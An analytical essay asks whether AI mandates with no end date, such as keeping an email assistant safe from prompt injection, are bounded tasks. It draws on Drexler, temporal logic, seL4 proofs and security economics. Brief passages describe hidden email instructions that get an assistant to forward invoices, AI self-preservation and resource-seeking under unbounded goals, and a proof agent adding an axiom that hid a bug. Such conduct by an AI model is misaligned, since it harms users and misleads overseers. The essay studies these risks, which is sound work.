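# Is an AI task with no end date a bounded task?

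## What counts as a bounded AI task, and the mandate that tests it

In writing on AI safety, a bounded task has limits on its objective, resources and time, so that at some point more effort or a longer run stops being worthwhile. Translating a letter is bounded, but making as much money as possible is not, because there is always more money to make and more time in which to make it. The distinction matters because of an old worry that a very capable AI system would resist being switched off and gather power for itself. This worry applies most clearly to systems with unlimited goals, so there is much less reason for it if people can get what they want from AI through bounded tasks alone.

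Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued at length that AI systems can do useful work through bounded tasks. But much useful work, such as keeping a bridge standing or a computer network free of intruders, has no natural end, and the people who ask for it don't set an end date. It is much less clear whether Drexler's argument applies to such work.

### AI as a set of services

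In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to how most earlier studies had pictured superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Those studies imagined a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world and perhaps rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler looked at the software AI developers were actually producing, which translated text, recognised faces or steered cars. He called what such software does a service, meaning a task performed for a client. The client may be a person or another program, and a large service can call on many smaller ones. If the range of services grows wide enough and includes developing new services, the whole collection can do whatever the imagined agent was supposed to do. Drexler named this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

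The model allows for agents. In a 2018 London talk with the same title as his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler counted self-driving cars as agents because they plan and make decisions, and he said the same of many systems that an army might use to carry out tactics. These systems remain services as long as their goals are bounded. The distinction that matters for safety is therefore between limited and open-ended work, and agents can do either.

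Drexler writes that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", which serves as his definition. His clearest case is language translation. A translation system takes in one text and puts out another, and it finishes each text without carrying any work over to the next. Such a system might draw on a great deal of knowledge, since some chemistry helps in translating chemistry books and translating novels requires a grasp of human motives. Even if its knowledge exceeded any person's, it would use all of it to turn one string of characters into another. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report pictured a future Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns but is still just a translation app.

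Drexler's model has held up fairly well as a forecast. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credited him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. The safety argument needs separate support, though, because AI products that arrive as services can still be put to open-ended work.

### Why a task that soon ends gives no reason to seek power

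The safety argument draws on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the debate. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals help with so many different final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Drexler lists five of these convergent instrumental subgoals. An agent with long-term goals does better if it continues to exist, keeps those goals intact, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Nobody has to program in a wish to survive, because surviving helps the agent achieve its goals.

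Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Drexler uses it to argue that instrumental convergence applies less broadly.

1. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a superintelligent system can serve a small goal that is soon over, such as translating one sentence.
2. The convergent subgoals are investments. They take effort now and repay it later, which is why they suit goals "of indefinite scope and duration".
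3. A task that is soon over leaves no time for the repayment. Effort spent on survival or on gathering resources is wasted, and the task goes worse for it.
4. Developers who train a system for good results at low cost are therefore training against such effort, and against the off-task planning that would lead to it.
5. More capability does not alter the sums. A brilliant translator of one sentence has no more use for a data centre next year than a mediocre one.

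A task's end date limits how much a system can gain from preparation. Suppose some preparation, such as hiding a backup copy of the system, uses up *k* units of value now and adds *b* units at every step after step *s*, until the task ends at step *T*. If *T* comes later than *s*, the preparation's net value to the task is *b*(*T* − *s*) − *k*. Otherwise, it is −*k*. A task such as writing a single sentence ends before the preparation adds any value, so the net value is −*k*. With no end date, even a tiny *b* eventually adds up to more than *k*, however large *k* is, unless the system gives distant steps less weight.

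Drexler does not discuss the cases in between at length. Preparation can also be worthwhile for a task with a firm end date three years away, as soon as *T* exceeds *s* + *k*/*b*. A bounded task therefore has to end before preparation becomes worthwhile, which is a stronger condition than having an end date.

Limits other than time also matter. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, yet one way to pursue it is to convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A game of chess ends, but "best possible" sets no upper limit on how well to play. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler says that when an objective has limits in space, time and scope, distant and long-term effects add nothing to the system's score. If the score also penalises resource use and unintended effects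 on people, harder optimisation tends to make those effects smaller. This seems right, but it relies heavily on the scoring, because without the penalty for resource use, the problem Minsky described returns.

Drexler accepts that some AI systems could be dangerous. His example is a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) that has free access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might profit by crashing a power grid. In a later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he grants that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves. But he claims that high capability does not require such goals, and that design choices and the structure of tasks determine whether a system has them.

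*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for a relevant range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. Drexler disputes the first claim with his argument from bounded duration. He disputes the second by arguing that many systems merely reason about goals without acting on any of their own, which is the main theme of Drexler (2025), *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. An end date matters only to the dispute over usefulness, so tasks without one could weaken only that part of his case.

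The 2025 essay itself raises this danger, in Drexler's description of "contingent agency", which is goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular conditions and not from intelligence as such. One condition he lists is "architectural choices creating persistent goal-maintenance". A system whose job is to keep something true for years may fit this description.

### A definition by effort

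Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have their own definition. *Task AGI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. An order has limited scope if the AI can accomplish it with a bounded amount of effort and resources, unlike a goal that it can fulfil more and more by trying harder.

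Under the full definition, a bounded task is a goal that a system can satisfy as completely as possible by optimising a limited part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. To test a goal, the policies open to the system are listed in order of the effort they take. If the system would prefer each policy to the less effortful one before it, however slight the gain, the goal is not a bounded task. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails because it covers every paperclip anywhere, at any future time.

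A modest goal with a deadline can also fail the test. A broomstick told to fill a cauldron by one o'clock, for example, keeps adding water because each bucket makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full. A goal passes if it has a threshold, such as finding any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. Once the system has found such a plan, it gains nothing from more effort. The test also applies to a system's inner workings. A component that tries to save memory "as far as possible" would be an unbounded process inside a bounded one.

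The two definitions agree about translation but cover different things. Drexler's covers what goes into a job and what comes out, which a client can check from the time taken and the bill. The alignment researchers' definition covers how the system ranks its options, which is harder to see from outside. For example, a system told to make some number as large as possible, with a hard cap of one hour of computing time, delivers a bounded result in a bounded time. But it would still rank a second hour above stopping, so it would have a reason to get around the cap. Drexler's price on resources closes this gap when developers build it into the system's objective, but an external cap alone does not.

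### Orders and open-ended mandates

Bostrom's terms "genie" and "sovereign" mark the same boundary. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. *Strategic AGI typology*, from the online alignment reference Arbital, describes an autonomous AI that is similar to a sovereign but more extreme, because it is intended "to neither require nor accept further direction".

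The word "sovereign" is misleading because it suggests a ruler of the world. *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI that worked in an office and took over nothing would count as one. The shape of its assignment makes it a sovereign. The summary also reports Bostrom's view that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine, which open-ended commands illustrate. "Keep the files safe" is a single command, just like "Fetch the file," which suits a genie, but a genie that accepts it never goes back to waiting for the next one.

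That has a practical drawback. *Task AGI* says such a system might be easier to build safely than a sovereign, partly because it can consult its user before and during each task. A sequence of separate orders automatically creates occasions to consult the user, whereas an order with no end creates only one, at the start, and somebody has to schedule the rest.

### Keeping an email assistant secure

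A company's staff might use an AI assistant to read incoming email, summarise it and draft replies. Anyone can send that assistant text, so an attacker can hide an instruction to it in an ordinary-looking message, such as an instruction to forward last month's invoices to a particular address. The assistant may comply because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the email as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

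The threat is current. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. The same month, *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026), drawing on interviews with five experts at a French cybersecurity conference, reported that even the best models cannot yet fend off such attacks.

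Suppose the company assigns a second AI system to keep the assistant secure against prompt injection, with no end date. This is a standing mandate, an instruction to keep some condition true with no stated end. The defending system may try sample attacks on the assistant, adjust its filters, restrict what it can do and research new attacks. The assistant's own task is still as bounded as translation, because it takes in one message and produces one summary. But for the defender's task, every limit in the definition is open to doubt.

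The objective has no clear limits. Engineers usually judge a defence against a threat model, a stated list of what they assume attackers can do, and this instruction comes without one. Read literally, it covers every future attacker, including those using methods not yet invented. It also leaves unclear how far the defender's responsibility extends. It surely includes the mailbox, and perhaps the company's network. The forums where attackers trade techniques are outside the company, but interfering with them might well prevent some attacks.

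More resources will nearly always uncover something else to fix. As long as no model reliably resists hidden instructions, another thousand simulated attacks will probably reveal another weakness, and fixing it will make a breach a little less likely. Under the effort test, that pattern is a warning sign. The company can set a budget, but that limit comes from its finances and not from the task, because the phrase "keep it secure" doesn't specify how much is enough.

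A translator is finished after handing over the text, whatever happens afterwards. The defender has nothing comparable to hand over, so after a year without a breach it has the same obligation as on the first day.

The company asked for an assistant that stays secure. The mandate's lack of limits might be careless drafting, and adding a threat model, a budget and a review date might be enough to fix it. Those terms would make the mandate look more like an ordinary contract, but an assistant secured within budget against last year's list of attacks is less than the company asked for.

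### Three durations

The phrase "with no end date" is also ambiguous because it can describe any of three things. The mandate's duration is how long the instruction stands. The system's run length is how long it operates before someone stops or resets it. Its optimisation horizon is how far ahead it counts consequences when choosing what to do. A long mandate does not imply a long horizon, though people easily assume it does.

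For example, a household thermostat has a mandate with no end date but a planning horizon of zero. Its owner wants the house at 20 degrees for as long as anyone lives there, and the device may run for decades. At each moment it compares the measured temperature with the chosen one and switches the heating on or off. It does not plan for next winter's fuel or try to prevent its own replacement, even though it could not keep the house warm after being replaced.

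| Case | How long the mandate stands | Run length | Optimisation horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No end date | Years | None; it reacts to the present reading |
| Translation service | No end date | One text | The text in hand |
| One-off design for a flood wall | Until delivery | Hours | Possibly the life of the wall |
| Defence of the email assistant | No end date | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

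The table includes the translation service because it is Drexler's model case of a bounded task, yet the provider offers it with no end date. In his talk, Drexler describes a system that turns one string of characters into another "again and again and again". The limits apply to each run, so the service can continue indefinitely without any run involving more than its own text. An endless mandate is therefore consistent with his model when the work divides into separate items. It is harder to say whether security work divides this way, because the company is paying for uninterrupted security, and a single lapse can break it.

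The flood wall is the opposite case. The system designing it runs for an afternoon, but the problem is long-term, and the scoring determines the system's horizon. If engineers score the design today on its merits, the system has no stake in what happens after delivery. If the system's score depends on whether the town stays dry for eighty years, it has a reason to influence events long after its run is over. Drexler relies on this difference when he says that high intelligence does not draw a system towards the convergent subgoals, even when people apply it to broad, long-term problems.

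The *T* that matters in the arithmetic of investments is therefore the optimisation horizon. A defender of the email assistant could have a very short one, checking each message as it arrives, blocking what looks suspicious and optimising for nothing beyond that message. Such a defender would gain nothing from self-preservation, however many years the company kept it switched on.

It might also be a poor defender because, unlike a thermostat, a filter faces attackers who study how to get around it. A company that has lost its invoices once will be inclined to pay for a system that looks ahead, remembers past attempts and prepares for the next kind of attack, and each of those improvements lengthens the horizon or the run. The instruction does not require a long-term planner, but one may be better at carrying it out.

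Two questions remain. Can anyone put real limits on the objective, resources and time of such a mandate without turning it into a different and less useful instruction? And if it has no end date, does fulfilling it bring back the long-term incentives for self-preservation and resource gathering that a bounded task was supposed to lack?

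## Whether a mandate with no last day can ever be fulfilled

The objective of a standing mandate raises questions that don't depend on the budget or on how far ahead the system plans. Computer scientists have studied such objectives since the 1970s because an operating system, like the defender of the email assistant, has to keep working and never delivers a final result.

### Forbidding something and requiring something

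Leslie Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of property that people need to prove about programs. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that two programs never write to the same record at once. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that a program will finish if its input is correct. The usual paraphrases are "nothing bad ever happens" and "something good eventually happens". "Safety" has a narrower, technical meaning here than in "AI safety".

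*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the definitions exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops just repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it begins with a finite sequence of states that cannot be continued into a run that satisfies it. By the end of that sequence, the bad thing has happened and nothing later can undo it. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into at least one run that satisfies it, so the good thing may still happen, however long it has failed to.

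"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A translation system, for example, must never hand over a wrong text (safety) and must eventually hand over some text (liveness), which completes the job. "Keep the assistant secure" only forbids something, so no event can complete it.

An instruction that only forbids things can also be satisfied by doing nothing. The company could secure its assistant against instructions hidden in mail by switching it off. A usable mandate therefore has to require some work as well, such as summarizing every message, which continually exposes the assistant to attack.

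### Four wordings for the email assistant

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, makes it easier to compare the ways the company could word its mandate. Let *p* stand for "no instruction hidden in an email is taking effect". Then ◇*p* ("eventually *p*") means that *p* is true now or at some later moment, and □*p* ("always *p*") means that *p* is true now and at every later moment. With a date *T*, □<sub>≤T</sub> *p* means "always *p* until time *T*". For a repair rule, let *b* stand for "a breach occurs" and *r* for "the breach is fixed". Then □(*b* → ◇<sub>≤24h</sub> *r*) means that every breach is fixed within 24 hours.

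| Wording | When events refute it | When events confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually *p* | Never | At the first moment without a breach |
| Always *p* | At the first breach | Never |
| Always *p* until 1 January 2028 | At the first breach before that date | On that date |
| Every breach fixed within 24 hours | When a breach has stayed open for 24 hours | Never for the rule, but within a day for each breach |

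The "eventually" wording is easy to fulfil and worthless to the company, because one quiet minute satisfies it whatever happens afterwards.

The company asked for "always *p*". A single breach refutes this for good, but a clean record never confirms it, because the next message may succeed where ten thousand others failed. Herley (2016) generalises this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. People can observe that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because security is a claim about the future. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes a prediction that an attacker will guess it one day. Defences therefore tend to accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can show that an existing one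 was unnecessary.

An end date makes it possible to confirm that the mandate has been fulfilled. If the assistant reaches 1 January 2028 without a breach, it has done what the company asked. Alpern and Schneider treat "until" as a mixture of safety and liveness because the closing event also has to occur, but a date is certain to arrive. However, the date does not limit the assistant's effort before then, just as the one o'clock deadline did not limit the broomstick's. Choosing an expiry date also has a drawback, since the company will still have mail to protect on 2 January.

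The repair rule turns one endless duty into a series of finite ones, because each breach must be fixed within 24 hours, although there may always be another breach. Without the time limit, the rule would be a liveness property of the type Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service, and a breach could stay open for a year without violating it, since the fix might still come. With the limit, it is a safety property, because any breach still open after 24 hours is a definite failure. An assistant that leaks invoices every morning and gets a patch every afternoon complies with the rule, even though the patch does not bring the invoices back. Such a rule therefore suits reversible damage, such as a website outage, much better than the loss of secrets.

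In practice, these verdicts depend on somebody noticing the breach. Herley's argument relies on people recognising a bad outcome when it occurs, but an assistant that forwards a single invoice may leave no trace that anyone looks at. The company could then wrongly declare success in January 2028. If the repair rule's 24 hours start when someone discovers the breach, a defender can also avoid breaking the rule by never looking for breaches.

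### What "all future attackers" means

A mandate to withstand all attackers is incomplete, even with an end date, unless it specifies which attackers count. Some future attacker might bribe the system administrator or replace the assistant's software with a copy that looks the same. If the mandate covers attackers who can do anything, no assistant is secure against them, and the mandate is impossible from the start.

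A threat model supplies the missing set. The company might assume that attackers can send any text by email, as often as they like, but cannot log in as staff or alter the assistant's software. This settles what counts as a breach, so the mandate has a definite meaning under any of the four wordings. If someone reads the mail with a stolen password, for example, the harm does not count as a breach of this mandate.

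It helps to list what attackers can do instead of listing known attacks, because a list of last year's attacks soon becomes obsolete, while "any text" already includes every trick that someone might write into an email in 2050. The set of attackers is infinite and extends indefinitely into the future, but it is well defined. A threat model specifies what attackers can do and an end date specifies when the work stops, so a mandate can have either without the other.

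Herley agrees that people can check whether a system meets a defined set of security goals, but they cannot be sure that meeting the goals will prevent bad outcomes, because an attacker may do something the model doesn't cover. The usual response is to extend the model after each surprise. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends this as a general policy and compares security tools to a fishing net. Some fish will slip through any net, so it is sensible to keep mending it where fish have escaped. But as Herley points out, people who add a goal after a breach are conceding that the original goals were only a substitute for what they wanted. The company can have a checkable version of its mandate, but it will still care about the attacks that this version leaves out.

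### A finite proof about every later moment

So far, the only evidence for "always *p*" has been a clean record, which can never be long enough to establish it. A proof can do better, because it draws on how a system works and not only on how it has behaved.

Lamport's first example shows how. A producer puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them, and a consumer takes them out. Both programs loop forever. The producer waits whenever the buffer is full, and the consumer waits whenever it is empty. Lamport wanted to prove that *n*, the number of messages in the buffer, always stays between 0 and *b*. In simplified form, the argument goes as follows:

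1. The buffer starts empty, so *n* = 0.
2. The producer adds a message only after finding that *n* is less than *b*. Between that check and the addition, only the consumer can change *n*, and it can only lower it. So *n* does not exceed *b* after the addition.
3. The consumer removes a message only after finding that *n* is greater than 0. Between that check and the removal, only the producer can change *n*, and it can only raise it. So *n* does not fall below 0.
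4. Nothing else changes *n*. The condition therefore holds after the first step, after the second, and after any number of further steps.

A condition that holds throughout a run is called an invariant. Someone can confirm it in an afternoon by reading the program, and the conclusion covers all later time. They could never confirm it just by watching the messages going in and out.

The requirement "the buffer must never overflow" is a serious counterexample to the idea that an endless objective needs endless work, because the work of making sure the buffer never overflows can be finished even though the requirement has no end date. The task also passes the alignment researchers' effort test if the assignment is to deliver a valid proof, because a second proof of the same statement adds nothing.

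### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof of this kind for a working system is for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so any fault in it can do unlimited damage. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues specified what each kernel operation must do and proved that 7,500 lines of C code always follow that specification.

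The proof extends Lamport's method to a much larger program. The researchers established about 80 invariants, including one that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. They allowed programs running on the kernel to change any data within their reach in any way. The result therefore holds for every program run on the kernel, including malicious ones not yet written. If the assumptions are true, none of these programs can crash the kernel or insert code into it. This is about as close as software has come to a guarantee against all future attackers, and it depends on a precise threat model, in which attackers control the programs but not the hardware.

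The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, puts the proof at 200,000 lines, all written by hand and checked by machine. The part of the proof linking the detailed design to the C code exposed 160 bugs, and testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them. Since then, the passage of time has created little extra work. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, although people have found small defects in the unverified parts.

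However, changing the code can require a lot of work. Klein and colleagues needed less than a person-week to update the proof after adding a simple operation. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke important invariants, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. The proof holds indefinitely only if the program stays the same, so a mandate to keep a constantly changing product correct still requires work for each change.

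The guarantee also assumes, among other things, that the hardware, the hand-written assembly code and the start-up procedure are correct, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer secrets from how long operations take. Efforts to close this gap are still in progress, according to abstracts for the seL4 Summit 2026, and Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* explains that they rely entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. Some assumption about the physical world will always remain, since a cosmic ray can change a value in memory regardless of the proof.

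Delivering a proof is easy to confuse with making sure that the kernel never fails in practice, but only the first assignment is clearly bounded. A system told to deliver a proof is finished when the proof checker accepts it. A system told to prevent every failure could go on to inspect the chip factory and shield the memory from radiation, and each step would make failure slightly less likely. The proof shows that people can convert part of an endless objective into finite work, but they have to assign that part and accept the proof's assumptions.

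### Proofs written by AI

Such proofs were rare for years because they took so much effort. AI has greatly reduced that effort, first for individual theorems and then for a whole kernel. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. An earlier system had proved 88 out of 1,077.

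A few months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested a general coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, on the lemmas of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. The agent had up to thirty attempts at each lemma, and a proof counted only if the checker accepted it. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules and 217 about standard libraries of the programming language Rust. Rango, a 2025 system, had proved 32 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark that Kan and colleagues consider easier. In all these tests, people had already written the statements to prove.

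In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify the complete kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system with 6,657 lines of code that its developers had not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, produced 1.6 million lines of proof, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The main theorem covers several processor cores working at once and power failures at any moment. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed error messages.

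The theorem states a safety property, so it would also be true of a system that printed nothing. It does not show that processes keep making progress, or that one process cannot leak data to another. Comparing 102 days with seL4's 20 person-years gives only a rough guide, because the two projects proved different things and seL4's researchers first had to develop many of their methods, but the reduction in human labour is clearly very large.

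People still had to do much of the thinking about what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that agents were good at completing proofs but poor at inventing suitable abstractions, and that without a precise goal they could spend days adding lemmas without making progress. In one case, an agent altered the xv6 code and added an axiom that hid a bug it had not noticed. A checker cannot verify that an axiom is true of the real system, so somebody has to read the final statement and its assumptions, which is feasible because they are far shorter than the proof.

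### Why nobody can write the same theorem for a language model

Cheaper proofs help the company only if it can state what it wants proved, and doing so is the main obstacle for the email assistant. Klein and colleagues caution that their proof does not make seL4 secure for every purpose, because "secure" would first need a formal definition, which depends on the application. They could specify which inputs are valid for a kernel operation and what must happen in each case. The obvious rule for the assistant, "never follow an instruction that comes from an email", would block legitimate requests, because ordinary business mail is full of instructions. A customer who writes "please use the new delivery address below" expects the company to act on it, but an attacker can write "please use the new bank account below" in the same form. Telling such messages apart depends on who sent them, whether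 they are true and what the company would want, none of which can be settled from the text alone. A specification would have to classify every possible message correctly, and if anyone could write such a rule, the company could use it as a filter.

A second difficulty is that training sets the billions of numbers that determine a language model's behaviour, and no designer gives each number a purpose. In a kernel, programmers can say what each part is for, and invariants describe those parts. Theorems about a language model are possible in principle, because its arithmetic is well defined, but there is no obvious equivalent of "no two objects overlap" from which to prove that the model treats its owner's mail properly.

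The company can still prove something about the ordinary software around the model. For example, it could prove that no message goes to an address outside an approved list unless a staff member clicks to allow it. The program that sends the mail can enforce this rule whatever the model produces, just as seL4 withstands whatever its user programs do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a similar result for xv6, that an arbitrary unverified program in their sandbox (a restricted environment) cannot modify any files except those it has inherited permission to write to. Proving the mail rule would be finite work, and within the threat model the proof would hold against every hidden instruction anyone ever writes.

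It would also cover much less than the company asked for. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant leave a payment deadline out of a summary, or describe a fraudulent request so convincingly that an employee approves it. Nobody has a theorem to prove for these harms, so the defender can only keep reducing the chance of a breach, usually at a rising cost.

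## The resources needed to stay secure without end

After the company settles what its mandate means, it must still decide how much to spend on it. It can limit spending in three independent ways. It can cap spending per period, for example at $10,000 a month. It can cap total spending, so that work stops when the money runs out. The third limit comes from how the defending system makes decisions, because at some point the system rates another hour of work or another simulated attack as not worth the cost.

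A night watchman costs the same every month, but the total cost grows for as long as the building stands. A finite proof like seL4's takes a limited amount of work in total, because it doesn't have to be redone until the program changes. A defender with a fixed monthly budget may judge at the end of every month that another $10,000 would be well spent, so its spending has a monthly limit but no natural stopping point. Drexler's phrase "bounded resources" describes a single run of a service. For a mandate that never ends, it could mean a limit on the total, a limit per period, or a point where spending more is no longer worthwhile.

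### How the risk adds up

The cost of lasting security depends on the hazard, the chance that a breach occurs in a given period if none has occurred before. If *h*<sub>1</sub> is the hazard in the first year, *h*<sub>2</sub> in the second and so on, the chance of getting through *n* years without a breach is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *h*<sub>n</sub>)

This does not require the years to be independent, because each year's hazard is the chance of failure given that the earlier years went well.

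| Hazard | No breach in 10 years | No breach in 100 years | No breach ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 5% in year 1, 5%/2 in year 2, 5%/3 in year 3, and so on | 86% | 77% | 0% |
| 5% in year 1, then half the previous year's figure | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A steady hazard of 1 per cent a year carries about the same total risk over the first ten years as one that starts at 5 per cent and halves each year. After that, the steady hazard keeps lowering the chance of survival, while the halving one soon becomes too small to matter.

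The general rule is that the chance of never having a breach stays above zero only if all the hazards, added together for ever, come to a finite number. One half of the proof uses the fact that 1 − *h* is never greater than e<sup>−*h*</sup>. *S*(*n*) is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. For the other half, the chance of a breach at any time after year *m* is at most the sum of the hazards after year *m*. If the total is finite, that remainder drops below one half once *m* is large enough, so an assistant that has survived until then has at least an even chance of surviving for ever. (This assumes that no single year's hazard is 100 per cent.)

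A falling hazard is therefore not enough for permanent security. In the middle row of the table, the hazard falls every year, but its sum still grows without limit, so the chance of survival drifts towards zero. The decline is extremely slow, and after a million years the chance is still about 49 per cent. No company would care about the difference between that and permanent security, but a system that took "for ever" literally might.

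The cost of keeping the hazard falling depends on whether protection lasts. If each yearly halving takes a permanent fix that costs $10,000, such as removing the assistant's access to files it never needed, the company pays $10,000 every year indefinitely, and its total spending grows without limit. If each halving instead requires one more monitoring service at $10,000 a year, the bill is $20,000 in the second year and $1 million in the hundredth, so yearly spending also grows without limit. A limited total would be enough only if the hazard kept falling after the defender stopped work, which is hard to imagine while attackers are still improving.

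An end date makes this much easier. To have a 95 per cent chance of going twenty years without a breach, the company must keep the risk of one at about 0.26 per cent a year. That is demanding, but the company doesn't have to reduce the risk further each year.

### A deadline does not make a maximiser stop

An end date changes what the defender has to achieve, but it does not determine when the defender will think it has done enough. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a broomstick must fill a cauldron by one o'clock. It scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by then and 0 otherwise. The goal looks bounded because it covers one cauldron and one morning, and no outcome scores higher than 1.

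The broomstick chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. It can never be certain the cauldron is full, because its camera may be faulty or its memory may be wrong. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure when the cauldron looks full, and each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. One more bucket brings it to 99.5 per cent and another to 99.75 per cent. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if using water doesn't lower its score, the broomstick keeps pouring until one o'clock and floods the workshop.

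Changing the decision rule solves this without changing the goal or the deadline. If each bucket lowers the broomstick's score by 0.1 percentage points, it pours three extra buckets and stops, because a fourth would add only about 0.06 points. If it only has to reach a 95 per cent chance of success, it needs no extra buckets. But Arbital warns that this threshold still allows excess, because flooding the workshop also gives at least a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron. The designers would need something else, such as a penalty for side effects, to ensure the broomstick picks a modest plan.

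A defender told to maximise the chance of no breach before 1 January 2028 will always have a reason to run another simulated attack, until it runs out of computing power. A defender told to keep the chance of a breach below 1 per cent each year, with no end date, can finish its work for this year and wait. The second defender does less work even though its task is open-ended, so the choice between maximising security and meeting a fixed target can affect effort more than the end date does.

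The threshold has to apply to the risk of a breach in each year, so that the defender does not have to keep improving for ever. A threshold of "at least a 95 per cent chance that no breach ever happens" would require endless improvement, because the hazards could add up to only about 5 per cent over the whole future.

The defender also needs a way to tell whether it has reached the target. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 299 independent attempts all fail is just under 5 per cent, so 299 failures in a row are reasonable evidence that the success rate is below 1 per cent, and testing can stop there. But the evidence only covers attacks like the ones tested. It doesn't cover an attacker who studies the defence and tries something else, and this is a serious problem for AI systems.

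### How much security is worth buying

Economists have a standard answer to the question of when to stop, which is to stop when the next dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb applied it to information security in 2002. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, sets out their model in a few symbols. *L* is the potential loss, meaning the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The vulnerability *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that remains after it spends *z*. The company chooses *z* to maximise its expected net benefit:

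(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. The best amount to spend, *z*, is then the amount at which the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose an attack on the email assistant is certain to come during the year and would cost the company $1 million if it succeeded. The attack starts with a 40 per cent chance of success, so the company expects to lose $400,000. One of the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb considered includes *S* = *v*/(1 + *z*/100,000), where *v* is the initial chance of success and *S* is the chance after the company spends *z* dollars on security. Spending $100,000 halves the chance to 20 per cent and cuts the expected loss by $200,000. Spending another $100,000 would lower the chance to about 13 per cent but cut the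 expected loss by only $67,000 more. The optimum is $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

For both of their families of functions, Gordon and Loeb found that the best spending is always below 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. They left open whether this held for every function that met their conditions. Willemson showed that it does not, using functions of the form *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where spending *b* removes the threat completely. With a slight change to the tail, such functions meet all the original conditions, and the best spending can come as close as one likes to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Without the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, it can approach 100 per cent. If each dollar does almost as much good as the one before, and removing the threat completely costs slightly less than the expected loss, it is worth spending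 the full amount. Kjell Hausken had already found cases above 37 per cent, but with functions that departed further from the original model.

Later work found that the 37 per cent rule holds when *S* is log-convex in spending, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). This means that each further dollar must remove no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the last one did. Nobody knows whether real defences behave this way. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson noted that the only empirical support came from a study of email viruses that compared just two families of functions, and that many others might fit better.

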